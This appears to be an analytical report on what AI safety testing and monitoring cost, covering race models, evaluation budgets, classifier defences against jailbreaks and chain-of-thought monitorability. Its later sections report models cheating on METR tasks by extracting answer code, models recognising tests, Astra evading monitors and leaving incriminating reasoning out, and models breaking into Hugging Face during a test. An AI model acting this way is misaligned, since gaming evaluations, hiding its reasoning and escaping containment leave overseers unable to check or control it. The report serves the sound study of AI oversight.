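With five buyers, each spends far more on safety than would maximise industry profit, but less than each would with only two buyers. Each buyer sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from making its chatbot safer. In the example, safety spending with either two or five buyers is below the level that maximises market welfare, which is company profits plus consumers' benefits from the service. Even this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. With many buyers selling very similar products, however, competition can push safety spending above the level that maximises welfare.

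The provider may also spend too little because its safety training helps every buyer at once, but it negotiates with each of them separately and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose further training would cost $3 million and save each of five buyers $1 million. If the provider can recover 40 percent of the savings through higher fees, it would receive $2 million, which is less than the training costs. It therefore does not do the training, even though the buyers would save $5 million in total. The buyers would gain by sharing the cost, but no buyer would pay $3 million alone to save $1 million.

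Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when buyers pay a fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the model than when they pay a higher price per token. Unlike a fixed fee, a higher token price makes buyers use the model less. This arrangement differs from a consumer subscription, where heavy use reduces the company's profit.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors that become steadily rarer as developers add training data. A company can learn from repeated mistakes such as bad advice or offensive answers, and can estimate what they cost. But it may have no examples of a catastrophe to train on, and most of the victims would be outside the market. Tsoy's main economic model also includes only one AI provider, so its results on competition apply to the companies that buy an AI model rather than the developers that build it.

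### An experiment with pairs of participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online; 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

Each round, both participants chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants shared it.

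Participants who chose Unsafe risked a setback only if they won or tied the race. Those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for those who had chosen it in every round.

These payoffs made it tempting to take a small risk. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two participants who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win, and with a maximum risk of 60 percent she could expect about 103 units. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 27 each. But a participant who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would lose the race and earn about 5.

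The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a condition with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 2.3 times as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the full statistical analysis, this held when both players had just chosen Safe, in which case one step of disadvantage raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

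The evidence that falling behind leads people to take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for participants' first choices (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe, being behind tended to be associated with less risk-taking. Earlier choices also affect who is ahead, so the analysis cannot establish that being behind caused people to take more risks.

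The experiment is even weaker evidence about companies. Participants decided alone over a £2 prize, with no customers, regulators or safety staff to consider, and the setback harmed nobody else. Unlike the participants, real developers don't know exactly how much risk a shortcut adds. Every participant had a rival, so the study cannot show whether people would have chosen Safe more often without competition. It does make it plausible that a developer may cut precautions because it has seen a rival do so.

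### Who bears the harm, what buyers see and what the winner takes

In Tsoy's model, buyers invest in safety because they pay for their own accidents, while the developers in Gan's model slow down too little because they share the cost of a catastrophe. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared catastrophe may not slow a race once it has begun. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a system if it doesn't, and the chance *p* of a disaster that would cost the company *D* is the same whichever of them deploys. If the prize for deploying first is *W*, deploying first is worth *W* − *pD* to the company and waiting is worth −*pD*. The company therefore gains *W* by deploying first, however large the disaster.

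This reasoning fails if waiting makes a disaster less likely. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down reduces the total risk a little, so the size of the danger still affects its choice. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals can sustain cooperation if the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the decision to cooperate before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes the rival is already racing.

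Tan proposes making the company that deploys an unsafe system liable for the losses on both sides. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody could collect damages, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter companies because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be small enough for a court to punish. That argument is less convincing for a company with few assets, because limited liability caps its loss, as it does for the owner of a nuclear plant.

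Even when buyers bear the harm, they will pay more for a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers, and warns that consumers may know too little about the products. Tsoy's result therefore fits large business contracts better than consumer chatbots. When a developer uses a model only inside the company, no outside buyer can demand safety, and CNAS notes that governments may also find such use hard to observe.

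Competition is most dangerous when the first developer to arrive gets most of the reward. In Gan's baseline, a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. If arriving early matters half as much, developers use 8 percent of their compute for capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, they use 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

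Being first is less of an advantage if customers can easily switch to a later model. Companies could also agree in advance to share the winner's gains, as Tan suggests. In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research then adds to one shared danger, so the hazard externality disappears too. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

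## What safety testing costs, and what is lost when it is shortened

A developer that tests less saves money and can release its model sooner. The loss in safety depends on which part of the work it cuts. Testers have to write the tasks, measure how well people do them, run the model many times, judge the results and prevent the model from doing damage during the test. More chips speed up the runs but help much less with the parts that depend on people.

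### Writing tasks and measuring people

A set of tasks for testing AI models needs regular repair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or a model could easily score points without doing the work.

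METR's larger task set, which has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, gave more precise results. With the old set, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. With the new set, it estimated 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which is still a range of about three to twelve hours.

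To measure how long a task takes, METR asks people to do it under much the same conditions as the AI and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses other evidence such as experts' estimates, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. If three people each spent ten hours on each of the other 26 at $100 an hour, their wages would total $78,000, and every failed attempt would add to the cost without producing a usable time.

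Biological tests can take years to prepare. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, belongs to a consortium that will develop tests for the European Commission over three years. Its work includes writing new tests, checking their quality and comparing AI systems with human experts.

Testing a model's hacking skill requires software flaws that the model has not already read about. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious, unpublished flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the company would have to bid against governments for them.

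OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, on recently disclosed security flaws, which cost far less than secret ones. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. The set will lose its value once later models train on the disclosures.

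### What a run costs

Running an agent once on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). A single demanding benchmark can cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of software tasks costs more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. Some agents also need chips for their own experiments. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can do AI research, puts the cost of a full run at over $300 in fees plus about $360 for the chips.

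Developers usually need more than one pass. Testing ten versions of a model in three configurations, with five passes each, takes 150 passes, or $330,000 at $2,200 a pass. A developer running its own model would pay less than these public prices. The benchmarks measure general ability rather than safety, although many tests for dangerous capabilities work the same way.

Testers can save money by capping how much an agent may spend on each attempt, but a low cap can make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of an attacker willing to spend more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) therefore measures how often security agents succeed at different spending caps. Anthropic's Mythos model found unknown flaws and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety. A test with a $10 cap might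 have missed this ability.

The cost of testing the newest models has risen even as AI has become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason.

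Safety testers have to examine the newest models, so they face the rising price. If the trend continued, tests that cost $10,000 on this year's best model would cost between $30,000 and $180,000 on next year's. Some evaluations are already expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle when OpenAI ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

Some savings do little harm. *EarlyEval* describes a method that stops a test run once software can predict whether the agent will succeed. On three benchmarks, the method substantially reduced token use with little change in success rates or rankings. It suits tests of average ability better than tests for misconduct, because an agent might do something dangerous in the skipped steps.

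### Judging the results and containing the model

Software can check whether a program works, but judging whether a model's laboratory advice would help someone grow a pathogen may take a biologist. Experts also have to review false alarms. If an automated grader wrongly flags one run in 1,000, a test of 30,000 runs produces about 30 false alarms, which take 15 hours to review at half an hour each.

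Testing for dangerous abilities also requires an environment the model cannot escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI later introduced stricter isolation, encrypted saved versions of unfinished models and monitored everything its agents did, including their written reasoning. Developers can spread the cost of a secure environment over many tests. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warned in Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders, so containment may become more expensive as models improve.

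### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

Detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs. Those runs would cost $150,000 at an illustrative $5 each, or $90 million at the $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent on ARC-AGI.

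| Independent runs | Cost at $5 each | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure | Failure rates that a clean result rules out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1,500 | 3% | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | $15,000 | 26% | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | 63% | Above 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | $150,000 | 95% | Above 1 in 10,000 |

300 test runs without a failure are good evidence against a flaw that causes a failure once in 50 runs, but almost no evidence against one that causes a failure once in 10,000. A tester who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model had the rarer flaw should lower her estimate only to 49 percent after 300 clean runs, and to about 5 percent after 30,000. In a product that handles ten million similar requests a day, the rarer flaw would cause about 1,000 failures daily.

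Cutting the number of test runs does less harm to estimates of average ability than to the search for rare failures. With 1,600 independent runs, a tester can estimate a success rate of 50 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points. With 400 runs, the margin is about 5 points, which may be good enough. But the same cut reduces the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure from 15 percent to 4 percent.

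METR's tests average results in this way. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran each model around eight times per task. At that rate, testing a model on the 228 tasks in the new set would take about 1,800 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure would be only 17 percent.

Real tests need more runs than the formula suggests. Running the same 100 prompts 300 times each gives 30,000 results, but the failure may occur only with a prompt that nobody tried. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the tester also needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000.

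Skilled red-teamers can reduce the number of runs needed. If they find a type of prompt that raises the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about 300 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Those runs cost $1,500, leaving most of the $150,000 for the experts' time. Their work shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

For a large developer, $150,000 is a small sum. The company in the earlier example, which lost $63 million from a two-week delay, would lose $150,000 in less than an hour of delay. How long the test takes depends on how many runs the tester can do at once. If each run takes half an hour, 30,000 runs take 15 hours when done 1,000 at a time, but a month when done 20 at a time. A developer that limits an outside tester's access can therefore make a cheap test impossible to finish before release.

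### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced its testing time, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved also said that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the shorter period "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

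The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had omitted some tests on newer models. The company had promised specialised checks for misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons. These checks could include fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected examples, to find out what a determined user might get from it. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, instead of the released version.

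OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning.

Automation could explain much of the shorter testing time, since a company with enough chips can run tens of thousands of short tests in a day. The six months for GPT-4 may also have included waiting and repairs. But automation does not explain why OpenAI left out fine-tuning tests on its newer models, so that omission is better evidence of reduced safety work than the shorter schedule.

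Testing time varied after that. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios they had days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

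SecureBio's test of Astra is the clearest case, because the organisation published its conditions. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days but provided four, or six calendar days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. In six calendar days, a tester limited to 20 half-hour runs at a time could complete 5,760 runs, which would give a 44 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

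This case does not show how long OpenAI's own staff tested Astra, or why SecureBio got so little time. Pressure to release the model is one possible reason. Another is that outside testers depend on developers' goodwill for access, and no law guarantees them a minimum testing period.

Developers often publish little about such limits. NPR notes that system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often give few details of how testers reached their results. SecureBio promises to disclose how long it had access to a model and, if that was too short, how this probably affected its judgment. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether testers found no problems after four days or after four weeks.

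### Weak tests that more time would not fix

Testing can also be unreliable when nobody has cut the budget. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts:

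| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure. Repeating the same tasks would not have solved the problem, because the model could have cheated again. Adding more long tasks might have helped a little, since excluding the runs with cheating left several long tasks with no data.

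Rare failures take more test runs to find when a model can recognise tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 real uses then appears only once in 100,000 test runs, and the tester needs 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the failure. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

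Some evaluators still find the results useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test's specific settings, but he also saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of a long-term goal. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol's misconduct, but warned that a future model that shows fewer faults might just be better at hiding them.

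Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score close to the maximum, are partly a cost problem. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure the limit of Astra's abilities, and running it more times would not have helped. Harder tasks can solve the problem, but they cost money. If a developer keeps using an old benchmark because a new one would cost $1 million, the test is weak because of cost pressure as well as technical progress.

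### Testing during training

Some evaluators want testing to begin during training, before a model can do harm inside the company. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued after the attack on Hugging Face that a smart model whose aims differ from its developer's would already cause harm during training or internal tests. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5 that developers should ideally assess such dangers before or during training.

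In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before giving many employees access to it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that can block internal use. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked all frontier developers to let independent evaluators working inside the company examine its training and oversight practices as well as its models.

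Besides reducing delay, early testing gives the company more time to fix what testers find. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to do this kind of testing, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, and METR will examine checkpoints and monitoring records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. A four-month assessment would be very expensive if it began only when the product was ready for sale.

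Outside testers can also look beyond a single release. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the most advanced abilities that OpenAI's models might have over the next six months and asked whether they could be dangerous. Its conclusion therefore depends less on one release date, but the estimate could be wrong if progress suddenly accelerates.

Repeating the $150,000 test at ten checkpoints during training would cost $1.5 million. Testing during training also creates a risk that the developer will train the model to pass the test without making it safer. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they cannot improve the model on particular questions.

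The finished model still needs its own test, because later training can change its behaviour and the developer may add safeguards only at the end. To save time, a developer could run the full set of tests on a late checkpoint and a small sample of them on the final version, then repeat the full set if the scores differ. The small sample would probably reveal a large change in average ability, but would probably miss a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

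## What monitoring costs per request, and how developers reduce it

Because a company pays for monitoring on every request, its total bill depends heavily on how many checks each request goes through.

### What a monitor does

A monitor first collects requests, answers, reasoning or actions. Software then scores them for signs of harm. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the answer or escalates the case to a more careful check. People review some of the escalated cases, and the company stores records so its staff can investigate later.

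Scoring requests takes computing power and reviewing them takes staff time, but storing their text is cheap. A company that handles 100 million requests a day and keeps 8 kilobytes on each collects 24 terabytes of records in a month. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing them costs $480 a month.

Monitoring can also make users wait, because a monitor that blocks harmful answers has to check each answer before the user sees it. A monitor that only alerts staff can run afterwards, but by then an agent may already have caused harm.

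### Screening in two steps

Companies can save compute by running a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive check only on suspicious cases. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check escalates a share *p* of requests, the average cost per request is

*c*₁ + *p*·*c*₂.

Suppose a developer runs a cheap check on every request, and that check sends 5 percent of requests to a more expensive one. If the first check costs 1 percent as much as running the model and the second costs 50 percent as much as running the model, monitoring adds 3.5 percent to the cost of each request on average (1 + 0.05 × 50). Running the expensive check on every request would add 50 percent.

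*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of running a quick check first to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that used little compute quickly rejected most of the candidates. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that does further calculations only when its initial result is uncertain. It was about as accurate as the full calculation and used a fraction of the compute.

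The drawback is that harmful requests that the cheap check misses never reach the expensive one. Suppose the expensive check alone would catch 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the cheap check escalates only 900 of the 1,000. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the system catches 95 percent of those 900, or 855. It therefore misses 145 harmful requests, compared with 50 if the expensive check ran on every request.

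Escalating more traffic recovers most of that loss. In this hypothetical example, the cheap check catches more harmful requests as the company lowers its threshold:

| Share of traffic escalated | Harmful requests escalated, out of 1,000 | Harmful requests caught | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 760 | 2% |
| 5% | 900 | 855 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 980 | 931 | 6% |
| Everything, with no cheap check | 1,000 | 950 | 50% |

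Escalating 10 percent of traffic instead of 5 percent costs another 2.5 percent and cuts the misses by more than half. Checking everything would catch only 19 more harmful requests and cost about eight times as much. A company trying to save money could instead escalate only 2 percent, and its staff might not notice the extra misses because a missed request produces no alert.

Random checks of cleared traffic don't help much when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of each day's 100 million requests are harmful and the cheap check misses ten of them. If the company sends a random 0.1 percent of cleared requests to the expensive check, the sample will include a missed harmful request about once every 100 days. Running known attacks through the system shows much sooner whether the cheap check is too lenient, but not how the system handles new kinds of attack.

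### Human reviewers and the alarm threshold

Human review can cost more than the monitoring software. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 100 million daily requests, it produces 100,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 3,333 hours, or 417 eight-hour shifts. Filling those shifts seven days a week would require about 583 people working five days each.

This review costs $100,000 a day at $30 an hour. The automated monitoring would cost $20,000 a day at the 0.02 cents per request assumed in the earlier example.

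If the monitor catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful requests, only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. A reviewer who checks 240 flags a day would see about one harmful request in a working week, and might start to dismiss flags without reading them carefully.

The easiest way to save money is to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.01 percent but also cuts the number of harmful requests caught from 90 to 70. The company then needs 42 reviewers a day instead of 417, which saves about $90,000 a day. The company can see the saving in its accounts within a month, but nobody may ever connect the harm from the 20 extra missed requests to the threshold.

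Automatic blocking removes most of the review work, but each false alarm then means refusing a legitimate customer's request. A company that does this 100,000 times a day still has a commercial reason to make its filter more lenient.

Some monitors produce far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs by its internal agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the most severe level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, so one person could spend an hour on each.

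OpenAI's monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and it found others. This is some evidence that the threshold was not too high, although the monitor and the employees may have missed the same problems. A public service would probably produce more alerts, because some of its users are trying to misuse it.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, so it could take someone through the many steps of making a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against such attacks. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and trained classifiers on examples that a model generated from it. One classifier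 checks the request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The researchers first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model it protected to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute.

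An improved version used less compute, adding 23.7 percent to the amount needed to run the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which was not statistically significant.

The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested the expensive prototype, not the cheaper version. Anthropic later invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. Its analysis covers 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels and spent about 3,700 hours in total. The defence held for five days, but four participants then passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

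### A cheaper and stronger successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system's compute cost and refusals had limited its use. The researchers first built an "exchange" classifier that read each answer together with the request, which made disguised content easier to recognise but cost 50 percent more than the older design. They then added two-step screening, and finally a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model produces internally as it writes.

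The table compares the new systems with a rebuilt version of the old design. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Added compute (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
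| Two-step screening | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with two-step screening | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The version with two-step screening but no probe escalated about 10 percent of traffic, and its cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one. The average cost per request was therefore about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 times the cost of running the expensive classifier. The cheap classifier accounts for about 77 percent of that, matching the reported share. Total cost was lower than with the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient expensive classifier would have cut the cost by a factor of three without any screening, so screening accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

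The probe saved much more computation, because the model has already done most of the calculations the probe needs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, and nearly all the added computation came from the more compute-intensive classifier.

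Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1 percent when the classifier protects Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be larger for a cheaper model. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running a model like Opus 4, cutting the overhead from 23.7 to 1 percent would save $227 million a year. A small host that spends $1 million would save $227,000, which might not cover the cost of developing its own classifier.

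For most of the comparisons, the researchers set the classifiers to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so these savings did not come simply from raising the alarm threshold. Combining the probe's scores with those of the separate classifiers also improved detection compared with using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

One of Anthropic's figures overstates the improvement in refusals. The company reports an 87 percent drop, comparing 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent measured in 2025, but the drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt old design. Adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036 to 0.050 percent, or 14,000 more per 100 million requests, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions. Some of the saving in compute may therefore mean more refusals for scientists.

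There is good evidence that the final system is at least as strong as the old one, but less evidence that it is stronger. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. If it were as weak as the old system, and every attempt had the same chance of success, there would still be a 12 percent chance of finding at most one. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which attackers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old system's rate.

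No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

This is the clearest case of cost pressure leading to cheaper protection without an obvious loss of quality. It required research funding, months of testing in which people attacked the system, and a developer that wanted to keep the protection while reducing its cost. Switching off the expensive classifier could have saved even more compute.

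### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it can sometimes detect an agent's intent to cheat before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. In 13 evaluations, monitors that read the reasoning almost always did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

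Readable reasoning takes extra compute. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can do about as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra compute and any small loss of ability a "monitorability tax".

For example, suppose a large model solves a task in 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 10 cents. A smaller model costs $4 per million but uses 40,000 tokens, so the same task costs 16 cents. If a monitor reads the tokens at 50 cents per million, monitoring costs half a cent for the large model and 2 cents for the small one. Switching to the small model therefore raises the total from 10.5 to 18 cents, or by 71 percent, and the user probably waits longer.

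These prices are invented, and the real tax depends on the models and the task. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and measured ability in mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off may differ for other models and subjects. One cheaper option is to ask the same model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer. OpenAI found that this made the model's behaviour easier to monitor, and a company can limit the questions to cases that need them.

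Pressure to save tokens could make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. OpenAI warns that limits on length encourage models to reason less. But in the two large training runs it examined, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that after researchers deliberately degraded models' reasoning, including by compressing it, further training could repair much of the damage. The same training also improved models that had not been degraded. If the method works on commercial models, a developer might be able to shorten reasoning and then restore some of its usefulness to monitors.

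Developers can also measure how much a cheaper method would damage monitorability before they adopt it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. These scores describe ordinary reasoning, so they cannot show whether a model would hide its aims. OpenAI has released data and code from its own evaluations, which lowers the cost for other developers.

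A model's reasoning can become less readable even when its developer is trying to keep it readable. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

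The overview does not link this decline to cost savings. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, and its other tests support that. But if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more misconduct.

### What the July 2026 incident changed

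The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than on research such as training and tests.

OpenAI turned off the filters that block hacking because it needed an accurate test. That does not explain why reasoning monitors covered research less fully, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have stopped the models from showing what they could do. OpenAI does not say in its report whether cost influenced the monitoring coverage.

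Better monitoring software would not have solved the whole problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff traced the activity to a safety test and advised that the test could continue.

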